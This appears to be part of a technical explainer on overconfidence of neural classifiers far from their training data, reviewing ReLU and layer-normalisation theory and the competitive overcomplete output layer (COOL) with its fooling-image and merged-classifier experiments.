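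These networks predict a number and have no softmax. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unbounded growth to such networks because a softmax probability cannot exceed 1. But a classifier's logits can grow in the same way, and growing gaps between logits push confidence towards 1. GELU alone should therefore protect a classifier no better than ReLU does.

### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation takes all the values in a layer for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the values also doubles the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Rashid and colleagues point out that the values in all later layers, including the logits, remain bounded however far the input is from the training data.

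Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. Without learned rescaling, a normalised vector of n features has length √n. If the output layer follows directly, one class's logit can exceed another's by up to √n times the length of the difference between their weight vectors, plus the difference between their biases. With 100 features, a weight difference of length 1 and equal biases, this gap can reach 10, which gives a two-class confidence of 0.99995.

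Batch normalisation provides no such bound. During training, it uses the mean and standard deviation of each batch of examples. After training, it normally uses fixed averages of these values stored from training, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another. This is another straight-line step, so the ReLU theorem still applies.

The bound from layer normalisation depends on a network's weights, which training might make very large. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. The prediction of such networks, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs.

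Without layer normalisation, the similarity can grow with the size of the new input, and some training sets make the prediction grow without limit. One normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the similarity below a constant, which keeps the average prediction bounded for any training set. This proof depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues showed that, even with layer normalisation, there may be no single bound on the predictions that holds for all weights that fit the training data equally well.

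They also tested networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the networks' predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data, but adding it anywhere in the network made them level off.

In a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a measure of protein structure, compared with 31% for networks without it. All these tasks involve predicting a number rather than a class. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that levelling off is wrong for the straight line. A classifier's confidence could also level off at 0.99.

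### What happens in transformers

Transformers often combine GELU with layer normalisation. Many also have a normalisation layer just before the output, which keeps their logits bounded, so the ReLU theorem does not apply to them. Rocha and colleagues still argue that transformers extrapolate badly, because every block contains an ordinary feed-forward network whose activation function determines how it behaves outside the training data.

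Tests of networks with layer normalisation have given mixed results. Kang and colleagues found that the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language transformer, also moved towards the cautious guess on unfamiliar Amazon reviews. But Gupta and colleagues found that the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the networks they tested to fool with evolved pixel noise. Layer normalisation keeps confidence from approaching 100% as inputs are scaled towards infinity, but it does not prevent high confidence on strange images with valid pixel values.

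### Unfamiliar directions and long distances

The drift towards caution that Kang and colleagues observed is compatible with the theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. They found that trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. The features of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs align with them less, so each layer passes on a weaker signal.

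A version of this rise in confidence has been proved for deep two-class ReLU networks with inputs no longer than 1 and no biases in the hidden layers. If the output layer has no bias either, multiplying the input by a positive number t also multiplies the output by t. Suppose an unfamiliar input of length 1 gives one class a lead of 0.01, for a confidence of 0.5025. Scaling that input to length 1,000 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995.

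An input in an unfamiliar direction can weaken the network's response, while greater distance from the training data strengthens it. Pixel values have a limited range, so the input vector for a photograph can't get much longer. This may be why predictions become more cautious in tests on images.

### Empty regions close to the data

The theorem does not cover the hole in the two-circle problem. The confidence there is explained by the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For two classes, the loss on a training point is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The total loss sums over only the training points, so the output in the hole does not affect it.

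Training can raise confidence in the hole as a side effect. The loss on a training point keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, from 0.0067 at a lead of 5 to 0.000045 at a lead of 10. Once every training point is on the correct side of the border, doubling the output layer's weights and biases therefore lowers the loss. It also doubles the lead at every other point, so at a point in the hole where one class leads by 2, confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

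Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits this growth. Hein and colleagues used it for all their networks, including the normally trained ones in the scaling test, so their results already reflect its effect.

In experiments on x², more training data mainly improved the placement of the bends in the fitted curve. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The number of noticeable bends rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052.

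An empty region produces no training errors to determine where the network's function should bend. The fitted pieces around the hole can therefore continue into it, and because they all favour the inner class at the circle, the network labels the hole as that class too.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The hidden layers can also cause high confidence by giving an unfamiliar input the same feature vector as a familiar one, which is known as feature collapse.

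*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why training might make classifiers confident far from the training data. It considers inputs with two independent parts, one that determines the class and one that describes the domain, such as the type of image. If all the training data come from one domain, the most compressed features that still determine the class contain no information about the domain.

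For example, a network might learn to tell healthy lungs from pneumonia using only chest X-rays. Information that separates X-rays from other images would not help it predict the label, because every training image is an X-ray. With fully compressed features, a photograph of something else could therefore give the output layer the same features as an X-ray of pneumonia. The theorem assumes that training compresses the features as far as possible, but ordinary training has no explicit term that rewards this, so real networks may keep more information.

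*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested for feature collapse by estimating how densely familiar examples fill the space around each input's feature vector. If an unfamiliar input has the same feature vector as a familiar one, the two must also have the same density. In an ordinary network, the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped. This is consistent with collapse but does not prove it, because different feature vectors can have equal densities. In a network with extra constraints on its features, the densities did not overlap, which rules out collapse only for the inputs tested.

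Even when feature vectors differ, their softmax probabilities may be the same. With K classes, the probabilities depend only on K − 1 gaps between logits, and each gap is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 features therefore uses at most nine directions in the feature space. A feature vector can move any distance along the other 503 without changing the probabilities.

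Training can also confine the features themselves to these few directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class converge to a single point and the resulting K points, one per class, form a symmetrical shape in K − 1 dimensions. It reports that the loss of feature directions is especially severe in networks trained on a single domain.

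If an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones only in directions that softmax ignores, a different output layer could still detect it. Only changes to the hidden layers can fix feature collapse, and Li and colleagues argue that larger networks and more training data are not enough.

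## How does a layer of competing duplicate outputs work?

The competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL), which Kardan and Stanley introduced in 2016, gives each class several output units and scores the class higher the more evenly those units share the probability. The design works if the units share evenly near the training data and unevenly elsewhere, because an unfamiliar input then gets a low score for every class.

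A shorter conference version, *Mitigating Fooling With Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer Neural Networks* (2017), followed a year later. The idea is loosely based on a hypothesis in neuroscience that several neurons, rather than a single "grandmother cell", recognize each concept.

### Training the duplicates

The output units for a class are called its member units, and together they form the class's aggregate. The number of member units per class is the degree of overcompleteness, ω. With k classes, the layer has kω units, arranged in ω blocks that each hold one unit per class. A single softmax covers the whole layer, so the probabilities of all kω units add up to one.

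Training on one example takes three steps:

1. Write a list of kω zeros, one for each unit.
2. In each of the ω blocks, replace the zero of the correct class with 1/ω. These are the targets.
3. Adjust the network by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy between the targets and the shares.

With three classes and ω = 2, an example of the second class has the targets 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0. Setting ω to 1 gives an ordinary classifier. The method leaves the hidden layers unchanged and needs no unfamiliar examples during training. It adds few weights when there are few classes. In Spigler's digit classifier, using ten units per class increased the number of weights from 1.31 million to 1.35 million.

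### Scoring an input

At test time, COOL combines the members' shares as follows:

1. Set the score of every class to 1.
2. For each member unit, multiply its class's score by ω times the unit's share.
3. Raise each class's score to the power σ, a setting called softness, which is normally 1.

For a class whose members have shares p₁ to p_ω, the result is

score = (ω^ω × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_ω)^σ

Suppose the six units in the three-class example have shares of 0.02, 0.55, 0.03, 0.01, 0.35 and 0.04. The second class scores 4 × 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.77, while the first scores 0.0008 and the third 0.0048.

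A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, and the factor ω^ω makes that maximum 1. A class's score can fall either because probability is spread unevenly among its members or because some of the probability goes to other classes. The table shows both effects at a softness of 1.

| ω | Shares of the class's members | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
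| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 and four of 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | ten of 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 10 | ten of 0.0999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

With ω = 10, a score of 0.99 therefore requires the class to hold about 99.9% of the total probability, evenly shared.

The class scores need not add up to one, so they can all be low at once, which is impossible with ordinary softmax. But low scores do not always mean an unfamiliar input. If the network splits the probability equally between "cat" and "dog" for a photograph of both, and evenly among each class's ten members, both classes score 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An unfamiliar image could get the same scores.

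Multiplying the shares can also change the predicted label. With ω = 2, a class with shares of 0.55 and 0.05 holds 60% of the probability but scores 0.11. A class with two shares of 0.2 scores 0.16, so it becomes the predicted label. Kardan and Stanley note that adding the shares instead makes COOL behave much like a conventional network.

The softness setting makes the scores more or less strict by raising each one to a power. A softness of 0.5 turns a score of 0.36 into 0.6. As a rule of thumb, Kardan and Stanley suggest choosing the softness so that the average score on held-out data matches the accuracy. If the average score is 0.9 and the accuracy is 70%, a softness of 3.385 makes them match, since 0.9^3.385 ≈ 0.7. They left it at 1 in all but one experiment. A shared softness keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot make familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate.

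### How closely the members must agree

The score is closely related to the training loss. The cross-entropy L on an example is the average of −log p over the correct class's members, so at a softness of 1 the correct class's score is

score = exp(−ω(L − log ω))

The loss reaches its minimum, log ω, when the score is 1, so training raises the correct class's score at the training points. The loss has no term that lowers scores elsewhere, so low scores there must have another cause.

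Low scores can come from small differences between the members' logits. If a class holds nearly all the probability and its members' logits have a small variance v, its score is approximately exp(−ωv/2). With ω = 10, the score falls below 0.99 once the standard deviation of the ten logits exceeds about 0.045, and below 0.5 at about 0.37. COOL is very sensitive to these differences, including those that occur on new inputs similar to the training data.

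### Does competition keep the members different?

If all members of a class had identical weights, they would have equal shares everywhere, and COOL would overgeneralize like any other classifier. Kardan and Stanley therefore have to explain why the members stay different.

They liken an aggregate to an ensemble. Any non-empty subset of its members could score the class, so they see training ten members as training 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models at once. But these models all draw on the same features and the same ten weight vectors, so they are far from independent.

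Their main argument concerns competition. Near a training example, the correct class's shares add up to about one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_ω ≈ 1

One member's share can then rise only if another's falls. Kardan and Stanley infer that the gradients of two members point in opposite directions, and that members with different starting weights will not become identical. Kardan and Stanley expect the members to divide the input space among themselves and agree only near the training data.

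This argument is heuristic, and the opposite gradients actually bring the members together. The gradient of the loss with respect to a correct-class member's logit is its share minus 1/ω. If ω = 2 and the members have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, their gradients are +0.2 and −0.2. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first logit and raises the second, moving both shares towards 0.5, where the gradients vanish. The loss doesn't penalize identical members.

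The same holds for the weights, by a calculation that Kardan and Stanley do not give. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights and biases of two members of one class, and let h be an example's feature vector, with an extra 1 for the bias. The two units have the same target on every training example, so a gradient step of size η changes the difference between them by

change in (w₁ − w₂) = −η Σ (p₁ − p₂) h

where the sum runs over the training examples. The member with the larger logit also has the larger share, so p₁ − p₂ always has the same sign as (w₁ − w₂) · h. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the distance between the two weight vectors can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

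Yet the update changes w₁ − w₂ only along directions in which the training examples have features. If the random starting weights differ along other directions, those differences remain after training unless weight decay shrinks them. When they remain, the members agree on the training data but disagree on inputs with unusual features. Kardan and Stanley want this outcome, but it comes from the random starting weights rather than from competition. This explanation also fits their finding that starting the output layer with widely scattered weights was enough to make the members diverse.

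This could help with inputs that ordinary softmax cannot tell apart. With 10 classes, an ordinary output layer responds to at most nine directions in the feature space. A COOL layer with ω = 10 has 100 units and can respond to up to 99 directions, provided the members differ along them.

### Evidence from other duplicate outputs

Later work on a related design, the last-layer ensemble, supports the view that duplicates become similar. This design puts several complete output layers, or heads, on the same features and treats an input as unfamiliar when the heads disagree strongly. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that heads trained on the same features and labels with the same loss may learn similar functions even when their weights differ.

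In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) trained 32 heads on the features of a network that classifies five of the CIFAR-10 classes, to measure how similar the heads' weights become. The heads differed only in their random starting weights. After training, they scored just 0.038 on a scale where 0 means that all heads have parallel weight vectors.

However, the small remaining differences were still useful. Disagreement between these heads separated familiar images from photographed house numbers with an AUROC of 0.845. Adding a penalty for similar weights raised diversity to 0.970 but AUROC only to 0.869. On a weaker network, the AUROC was 0.697 without the penalty and 0.685 with it. This evidence about COOL is indirect, because each of these heads has its own softmax and the score is not a product.

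Some designs use an explicit constraint, rather than the random start, to keep their outputs different. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018) trains a set of small functions to output zero on the training data. Many functions can do this and still differ on other inputs, so a large output suggests an unfamiliar input. An orthonormality constraint, which COOL lacks, keeps the functions from becoming copies of one another.

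In *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles* (2021), Kardan, Sharma and Stanley later created differences between networks by giving each one a different task. They trained an ordinary classifier alongside networks that sorted inputs into groups of the same classes. With four classes A to D, one network might separate {A, D} from {B, C} and another {A, B} from {C, D}. An input cannot be more likely to belong to A than to a group containing A, so each class's final probability is the smallest probability that any network assigns to that class or a group containing it.

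Suppose the ordinary classifier gives A a probability of 0.97 and the other classes 0.01 each. If the first grouped network gives {A, D} 0.95 but the second gives {A, B} only 0.1, the probability of A drops to 0.1, and no other class has a higher probability. As in COOL, contradictory outputs lower every score, but these networks cannot become copies of one another because they learn different labels. This method needs several complete networks instead of a few extra output units.

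### Far from the training data

COOL has one provable advantage over an ordinary output layer. It follows from Hein and colleagues' ReLU theorem if we treat each member unit as a separate class, though neither they nor Kardan and Stanley give the proof.

Along almost every ray from the origin, one unit's share then tends to 1 and the others to 0, provided no two units have the same row of slopes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this limit a "one-hot vector". When ω is at least 2, every class therefore has at least one member whose share tends to 0. The other factors in the class's product are each at most ω, so the class's score also tends to 0.

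The growing gaps between logits that make an ordinary classifier certain therefore make COOL reject the input. Consider two classes, A and B, with two members each, and suppose that their logits in the last region are

A: 1.2x + 0.5 and 1.1x + 1.5

B: 0.7x + 1 and 0.6x + 2

The members of each class agree at x = 10, where the training data might lie, and separate slowly beyond it.

| x | Gap between A's members | A's total share | A's COOL score |
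|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 4 | above 0.999999999 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 9 | above 0.999999999 | 0.0005 |

Ordinary ensembles lack this property. Their networks have separate softmaxes, so all of them can become certain of the same class, whereas two COOL members can never both have more than half of the probability. Ulmer and Cinà proved that the uncertainty scores of ReLU ensembles settle at fixed values far from the training data. COOL's scores also settle, but at 0, which is the right value for rejecting an input. Bayesian ReLU networks fall between ensembles and COOL. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, their two-class confidence tends to a constant below 1, though not necessarily to 0.5.

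The result fails if all members of the leading class have the same slope along the ray. Their shares then stop changing, and if their constants are also equal, the score tends to 1. If the slopes are nearly equal, the score still drops, but farther along the ray. For example, if the slopes of A's members differed by 0.001 instead of 0.1 and the members still agreed at x = 10, the score would not fall to 0.79 until x = 1,010. Training makes the members' weights more similar, so such delays could well occur.

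The theorem can also fail if the hidden units level off, as sigmoid units do, because the gap between two members' logits then has an upper limit. If that limit is 0.2, a class with ω = 2 that holds all the probability never scores below 0.99, however far away the input is. Kardan and Stanley used sigmoid hidden units in their digit classifiers, so the theorem does not cover them. Consistent with this, Spigler fooled COOL digit classifiers far more often when they had sigmoid hidden units than when they had ReLUs, though the theorem does not strictly apply to either because pixel values are bounded.

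The derivation gives no guarantee for inputs at ordinary distances. Like the original theorem, it doesn't cover the hole in the two-circle problem. It also doesn't cover near-OOD inputs, such as a handwritten letter shown to a digit classifier.

### Maps of the two circles

On the two-circle problem, COOL also avoided overgeneralizing into the hole. Kardan and Stanley used five members per class and hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The inner class scored high in a ring around its training points and low in the hole, and the outer class scored high only in a band around its own circle. A conventional network with the same hidden layers gave high scores both in the hole and across the plane outside the circles.

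With the same hidden layers, ten members per class gave less overgeneralization than two. This may be partly because extra members make the scores stricter. When the members' logits have the same variance, the approximation exp(−ωv/2) gives the same result for ω = 10 as for ω = 2 with a softness of 5. The comparison used a softness of 1 for both, so the maps do not show whether extra members also improve the shape of the high-scoring region. Kardan and Stanley typically set ω to 5, 10 or 20 and did not tune it systematically.

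More hidden layers had the opposite effect. With five members per class, a network with one hidden layer of 200 units kept the hole clear, but networks with five hidden layers sometimes partly filled it. The deeper networks were also wider, so depth might not be the only cause. Either way, COOL's success in the hole depends on the hidden layers as well as the output layer.

Kardan and Stanley also removed the softmax to test the role of competition. The members of each class then converged, and the network overgeneralized again. The maps for the two classes were not exact complements, and Kardan and Stanley take this as a sign that duplicates help a little even without competition. The comparison is slightly uneven because this network had hidden layers of 600 and 200 units.

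The result shows that the shared softmax matters, but not necessarily because it keeps the members' weights apart. It also makes the class score sensitive to small differences between the members' logits. Suppose a class has two members with logits of 20 and 22, far above those of the other class. With separate sigmoids, both outputs would be almost exactly 1, and so would their product. With a shared softmax, the members have shares of 0.12 and 0.88, and the class scores 0.42.

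In a variation on the problem that keeps only one circle, the second class is a single point away from the circle, repeated in the training set until the classes are equal in size. COOL confined the first class to its circle even with so little information about what lies outside it, while a conventional network did not.

### Softness on the Iris flowers

The one experiment that varied softness used the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species of iris. Kardan and Stanley chose this dataset as an example of sparse data, where leaving out even a few flowers can noticeably harm a classifier. They used only the length and width of the sepals so that they could plot the results.

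At a softness of 1, each species had a high score in a small region around its examples, and at 0.5 the regions were larger. Kardan and Stanley suggest that this adjustment can significantly improve generalization, but they give no accuracy figures with the maps. The larger regions might include more irises of each species, or more measurements that belong to none of them.

### The spiral and the GANs

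In the spiral inside a circle, the training points become sparser towards the spiral's outer end. After Kardan and Stanley trained COOL for 5,000 passes through this data, its score also fell as the points became sparser. They conclude that COOL can capture both the distribution of the training data and the border between the classes.

The loss does not reward this thinning. Every spiral point has the same targets however close its neighbours are, and the two curves do not overlap, so a perfect fit would give a score of 1 at every training point. Dense stretches contribute more to the total loss because they contain more points, so the network may fit them first. If so, the thinning reflects an incomplete fit and would fade with longer training or a more flexible network.

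Kardan and Stanley compared COOL with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They trained a separate GAN for each class and used its discriminator's output as the class's score. The discriminators did not reproduce the thinning in any of the 20 attempts. Their high-scoring regions for the two classes also overlapped, as might be expected when neither GAN is trained on the other's class.

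Kardan and Stanley suspect mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the variety in the data. But even a perfect GAN would fail this test. If p_data and p_gen are the densities of real and generated examples, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

When the generator matches the data perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 at every point on the spiral, dense or sparse, so its output is a poor measure of density. A fairer comparison would use a method that estimates density directly, such as placing a small bell curve on each training point and adding up the curves. This works well with two inputs.

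## How well have competing duplicate outputs done in tests?

COOL usually makes digit classifiers harder to fool, but it also lowers their confidence on many genuine images. Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Kardan and Stanley tested their design on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Spigler repeated the fooling test, measured how much worse COOL does on genuine images, and compared COOL with a score he devised.

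### A network that generates fooling images

Kardan and Stanley searched for fooling images with a second network, the fooling generator. A trial against one target digit works as follows:

1. Draw a 28 × 28 image of random noise, which stays the same throughout the trial.
2. Pass the noise through the generator, a single layer of 784 sigmoid units with about 615,000 adjustable weights. Each unit outputs one pixel value between 0 and 1.
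3. Run the resulting image through the classifier and measure how far its output is from the target digit.
4. Adjust the generator's weights by gradient descent to reduce that error. The classifier does not change.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier's confidence in the target digit exceeds 99%, or give up after 10,000 updates.

The generator was tested in 20 trials per digit, 200 in all, against each of two convolutional networks, one with an ordinary output layer and one with ten COOL member units per class. The networks were almost equally accurate on real digits, at 99.14% for the ordinary one and 99.18% for COOL. The generator fooled the ordinary network in every trial, after fewer than 13 updates on average. It fooled COOL in 47% of trials, with an average of more than 5,000 updates, and never succeeded when the target digit was 1. The ordinary network also confidently labelled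 unmodified noise an 8 more than 60% of the time, while such noise never fooled COOL.

Part of the difference in updates may come from how failed trials were counted. Kardan and Stanley do not say whether their average includes them. If it does, and each failure counts as 10,000 updates, the 53% of trials that failed account for 5,300 updates of the average.

The 99% threshold is also stricter for COOL, because a class with ten members needs about 99.9% of the total probability to reach it. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a search that reaches 99% in 13 updates would probably reach 99.9% soon afterwards. But some genuine digits will also miss the threshold, and the 99.18% accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every correct label, however low the score.

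### Spigler's replication

Spigler reported thresholded accuracy alongside the fooling rate, because a network with low confidence on every input would have a fooling rate of zero. He used thresholds of 90% and 99% for both measures and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. His networks had more filters than the original networks and used ReLU hidden units instead of sigmoid ones. The table includes his own design, which combines a classifier with an autoencoder.

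| Network | Accuracy, no threshold | Thresholded accuracy, 90% | Thresholded accuracy, 99% | Trials fooled, 90% | Trials fooled, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 99.23% | 99.00% | 100% | 99% |
| COOL | 99.33% | 98.10% | 93.54% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Autoencoder | 98.98% | 98.11% | 96.80% | 0% | 0% |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 91.65% | 90.91% | 89.27% | 100% | 30.5% |
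| COOL | 91.23% | 87.00% | 65.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 91.59% | 77.80% | 64.87% | 0% | 0% |

At the 99% threshold, COOL's fooling rate on MNIST was far below the original 47%, but the threshold excluded correctly labelled digits that made up about 6% of the test set. On Fashion-MNIST, the correctly labelled images it excluded made up about 26% of the test set. Much of this loss comes from multiplying ten shares, since small disagreements between the members are enough to pull a score below 0.99.

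Comparing COOL at a 90% threshold with the ordinary network at 99% is fairer, because their thresholded accuracies are closer. On MNIST, COOL's thresholded accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, and its fooling rate was 34.5% instead of 99%. On Fashion-MNIST, its thresholded accuracy was 2.3 points lower, and its fooling rate was zero instead of 30.5%. COOL therefore did more than lower all confidences by the same rule, at least on MNIST.

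The Fashion-MNIST result is harder to interpret. Just raising the ordinary network's threshold from 90% to 99% cut its fooling rate from 100% to 30.5% and lowered thresholded accuracy by only 1.6 points. A threshold of 99.9% might have cut the fooling rate much further, but Spigler did not test it.

### ReLU and sigmoid units

Spigler traced most of the difference between his fooling rates and the original ones to the hidden units. When he switched all his networks to sigmoid units and kept the 99% threshold, the generator fooled COOL in 95.5% of trials and the ordinary network in 91%. COOL's thresholded accuracy was also lower, at 96.55%, compared with 98.39% for the ordinary network.

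COOL still slowed the search, which needed about 2,204 updates on average, compared with 519 for the ordinary network. But Spigler's test did not reproduce the protection that Kardan and Stanley reported, although both used sigmoid units. Spigler's networks had more filters and trained for a fixed 100 passes through the data, while Kardan and Stanley's trained for at most 200 passes with early stopping. If such details can raise the fooling rate from 47% to 95.5%, results from a single pair of trained networks are weak evidence about COOL in general.

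The fooling rate also depends on how the generator searches. Spigler raised the generator's learning rate a hundredfold and tested the ReLU networks again at the 90% threshold. The generator fooled the ordinary network in fewer than three updates, and the fooling rate for COOL rose from 34.5% to 56.5%. The faster search found fooling images that must have existed all along, so a failed trial shows only that one search did not find an image.

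### Searching on the final score

All these searches tried to raise the member units' shares. Spigler also had the generator target the final scores directly, at the 99% threshold. It never fooled COOL, and it fooled his own design in 1% of trials. These two figures do not support his conclusion that his design significantly outperforms the others even under this attack.

COOL's perfect result is suspicious, however, because the earlier search on the shares succeeded in 4.5% of trials. The score depends on the same cross-entropy as that search, so with ten members, a search on the score should follow the same gradient, only ten times as steep.

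Rounding is one possible explanation. If the target digit's ten members each start with a share of one millionth, their scaled product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The generator would then have no gradient to follow. Using the logarithms of the shares would avoid this problem and make the test much more informative.

### The autoencoder score

Spigler's design multiplies the classifier's probabilities by a score based on how well a denoising autoencoder reconstructs the image. For an input x with D pixel values and a reconstruction r(x), the score is

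c(x) = exp(−(α/D) × ‖r(x) − x‖) × Γ(x)

Here ‖r(x) − x‖ is the length of the reconstruction error, and α sets how strongly errors count. When the training noise is small, r(x) − x is roughly proportional to the gradient of the log data density. The reconstruction error is therefore also small at low points of the density, such as the hole in a ring, despite the lack of data. The factor Γ lowers the score at these points.

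With α = 20, Spigler's setting for the 90% threshold, an image is rejected if its typical error exceeds about 0.15 per pixel, however certain the classifier is. To fool the system, an image must therefore be easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct as well as easy to classify. The main test did not search for images that meet both conditions, because its generator used only the classifier's output and ignored the autoencoder. Spigler acknowledges that this favours designs whose confidence does not depend directly on the classifier's output.

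The comparison with COOL at the 99% threshold is also uneven because Spigler adjusted his own method's scores but reports no such adjustment for COOL. He lowered α from 20 to 3 for that threshold on MNIST, which raises the first factor of the score to the power 0.15, so a factor of 0.90 becomes 0.984. COOL's softness setting likewise raises its scores to a power. With a softness of 0.15, COOL would need an original score of only 0.935 to pass the 99% threshold. Its thresholded accuracy would then be between 93.54% and 98.10%, but its fooling rate would also rise from 4.5% towards 34.5%.

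Even without this adjustment, COOL did better than the autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST. The generator fooled neither design, and COOL's thresholded accuracy was higher by 9.2 points at the 90% threshold and by 0.4 points at 99%. On MNIST at the 90% threshold, the two had almost the same thresholded accuracy, but the generator fooled COOL in about a third of trials.

Another experiment supports the autoencoder approach. Spigler trained the network with a heavy penalty on large weights and again had the generator optimize the final score. The network ended every trial with high confidence, but the images closely resembled real digits, so they were not fooling images. A classifier that is confident only near its training data should behave this way. The penalty reduced thresholded accuracy to 87.84%, so many genuine digits fell outside the region of high confidence.

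### Merging separately trained classifiers

In their most informative test, Kardan and Stanley trained five networks on two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). They then ran every test digit through all five and took the class with the highest output among the ten. This test needs no threshold or artificial images.

If the digit is a 7, the network trained on 6 and 7 should give a high output, and the other four should give low ones. An ordinary network trained on 0 and 1 cannot give two low outputs, because the larger of its two probabilities is always at least 0.5. If it assigns a higher probability to 1 than the 6-and-7 network assigns to 7, the merged system makes a mistake.

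Kardan and colleagues, who returned to this test in 2021, point out that merging can never raise accuracy, because the merged system can classify an image correctly only if the network trained on that image's class also does. Any drop in accuracy after merging is therefore due to confident outputs on unfamiliar classes.

The table gives the merged accuracy of a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and of convolutional networks. In the last column, COOL's member shares are added instead of multiplied.

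| Data and network | Ordinary | COOL, multiplied | COOL, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test, perceptron | 64.4% | 82.2% | 64.9% |
| MNIST test, convolutional | 79.4% | 87.6% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 test, convolutional | 48.6% | 47.1% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 training images, convolutional | 64.2% | 74.3% | 66.4% |

The MNIST gains are the best evidence that COOL's scores contain useful information. Making every score stricter could explain COOL's results in the fooling test but not these gains, because raising all the scores to the same power leaves the highest one highest. The column for added shares shows that most of the gain comes from the multiplication. The unfamiliar inputs are also realistic, since each network has to handle digits that resemble its own.

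Kardan and Stanley also report gains of about 13 points for convolutional networks and 25 for perceptrons in a version without batch normalisation. That version is less convincing because they tuned the networks with validation images of all ten digits, whereas in the main experiment they tuned each network with validation images of only its own two classes.

On CIFAR-10, COOL improved the merged accuracy by 10.1 points on training images but reduced it by 1.5 points on test images. Kardan and Stanley attribute this to a large difference between the two sets. But CIFAR-10's test images are a random sample from the same collection as its training images, so ordinary overfitting is a more likely cause. In that case, the members learn to agree on the training photographs but disagree on new photographs of the same classes, and a low COOL score could mean only that the network has not trained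 on that photograph.

### Learning from a single class

In the hardest version of the task, a network gets real examples of only one class. Kardan and Stanley trained ten such networks, one per digit, and gave each a second class made of a single image of random noise, repeated until the two classes were the same size. They ran each test digit through all ten networks and chose the digit whose network had the highest output. Over five runs, COOL with 80 members per class averaged 75.7% accuracy, compared with 60% for the ordinary network. They had also tried 20 and 50 members, and found that more members gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection.

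They then counted how often each network rejected other digits, treating any output below 0.5 as a rejection. The ordinary networks rejected almost none, while COOL rejected about 60% once its accuracy had levelled off. The threshold is again stricter for COOL. If a class's 80 members share its probability evenly, a COOL output of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary confidence of about 0.991. Even at this level, COOL accepted about 40% of the digits it should have rejected.

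COOL did badly in Spigler's one-class test, which uses only one class for training. Its AUROC for separating that class from the others averaged 0.753 over ten problems, compared with 0.964 for his autoencoder score and 0.952 for a one-class SVM. The SVM is an older method that looks for a border separating the training examples from the origin of a feature space. Spigler ran the test on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but gives only one figure per method in the text.

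COOL needs a second class because, if every training example has the same targets, the network can reach the lowest possible loss by ignoring the input and always producing those targets. An autoencoder does not have this problem, because it has to reproduce each image. Spigler's test therefore shows that COOL cannot replace a true one-class method, but it does not repeat Kardan and Stanley's experiment with the noise image.

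Spigler also trained on anywhere from one to ten of the classes and tested on all ten. He repeated each setting with ten random choices of classes and required 99% confidence to accept a label. He concluded that the autoencoder score performed best overall. COOL was at a disadvantage here as well, because that threshold excludes many familiar images.

### Accuracy and training speed

COOL does not appear to reduce accuracy when no threshold applies. Kardan and Stanley trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 ten times with COOL and ten times without. The COOL networks reached significantly higher accuracy and converged more than twice as fast. Both designs used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

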